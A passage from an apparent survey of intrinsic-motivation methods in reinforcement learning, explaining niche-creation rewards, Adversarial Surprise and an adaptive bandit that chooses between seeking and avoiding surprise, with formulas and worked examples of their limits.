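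These results are better than the IC2 formula alone would suggest. In the example, never looking earns as much as tagging, because a belief that stays equally uncertain doesn't change. An agent that happens to see a particle may still have a reason to tag it, since its belief would otherwise change as the particle moved. Niche creation plus information gain also gave the agent a lot of control, but in the example, watching earns as much as tagging under this combined reward. In a 3D room, the agent with the combined reward tended to trap a bouncing box against a wall without freezing it. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the agent let the box keep moving a little so that it could keep gaining information.

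The method also needs experience of the moving objects, because an agent whose model doesn't include them has no uncertainty to reduce. A separate policy collects this experience by seeking states where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that robots with niche-based rewards might learn to trap or disable one another, and that without safeguards an agent might do the same to living things.

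### Two policies with opposite aims

Adversarial Surprise, a method by Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, has two policies take turns controlling one agent. The Control policy seeks familiar observations and receives log p_θ(o) for each observation o, with p_θ fitted to the current episode as in SMiRL. The Explore policy tries to leave the agent where Control will have trouble finding anything familiar. At the end of its turn, Explore receives

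r_explore = −Σ log p_θ(oₜ)

where the sum runs over Control's next turn.

The researchers explain why an agent that simply maximises the variety of its observations fails. If no two places can look the same, the entropy of the observations splits into two parts:

H(o) = E[H(o | s)] + H(s)

H(s) measures how widely the agent spreads its time over places, and H(o | s) measures how much the view varies in one place. To maximise the total, the agent should spend time in each place in proportion to e^h, where h is the entropy of the view there. If there are ten rooms that always look the same and a television that shows one of 30 pictures at random, the agent should spend 30/(10 + 30), or 75%, of its time at the television.

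In the two-policy game, Explore gains little by leaving the agent at the television if Control can move the agent away. In practice, the algorithm counts only the second half of Control's turn, which gives Control time to do this. A television with a remote control should be even less of a problem, because Control can stop pressing the button. But if the noise is too far from any quiet place for Control to reach one in time, Explore gains by taking the agent to the noise. The proof that the method covers the underlying states therefore relies on an assumption about how common quiet states are.

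In tests, Adversarial Surprise explored more effectively than RND and SMiRL and earned more task reward in Atari and Doom without further training. Designers must still choose how long each policy acts, and Hugessen and colleagues note that training two opponents can be unstable. They also describe a 2022 method by Zhao and colleagues that instead trains one agent with separate surprise-seeking and surprise-avoiding skills. Like Adversarial Surprise, it switches between the two aims on a fixed schedule.

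### Letting the agent choose the sign

Hugessen and colleagues use a bandit algorithm to choose between seeking and avoiding surprise at the start of each episode. The bandit's feedback is

f = |H − H_random| / H_random

where H is the entropy of the states in the episode and H_random is the average for a random agent. The idea is that an agent which moves the entropy far from the random level, in either direction, must have some control over its environment.

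The bandit chose to seek surprise in the maze and to avoid it in Tetris, and the agent did well in both. It also chose to avoid surprise on a large map with butterflies, where the agent caught more than half of them. On a small map, seeking and avoiding surprise changed the entropy by about the same amount, and the bandit settled on seeking it, which was the wrong choice for catching butterflies. It made the same wrong choice on a large map crowded with butterflies, because a random agent already caught many of them there, which left more room to raise the entropy than to lower it.

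In simplified versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout, the adaptive agent scored about as well as one trained on the game's reward. In Space Invaders and Seaquest, agents trained on the score experienced about as much entropy as agents acting at random, so the adaptive agent had little to learn from. Controlling entropy is therefore not always related to the task.

The feedback formula also favours raising entropy when the observations are made of on-off values. Their entropy can't fall below zero, so an agent that avoids surprise can never get feedback above 1, a limit that doesn't apply to an agent that seeks surprise. Suppose one of seven actions presses a button that fills a dark screen of 200 pixels with static for one step, and nothing else in the view changes. If the algorithm treats each pixel separately, as Hugessen and colleagues did in most of their tests, a random agent's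 entropy is about 51. Never pressing the button lowers it to 0 and gives feedback of 1, but pressing it at every step raises it to 139 and gives 1.7. The bandit would therefore choose to seek surprise, and the agent would keep filling the screen with static.
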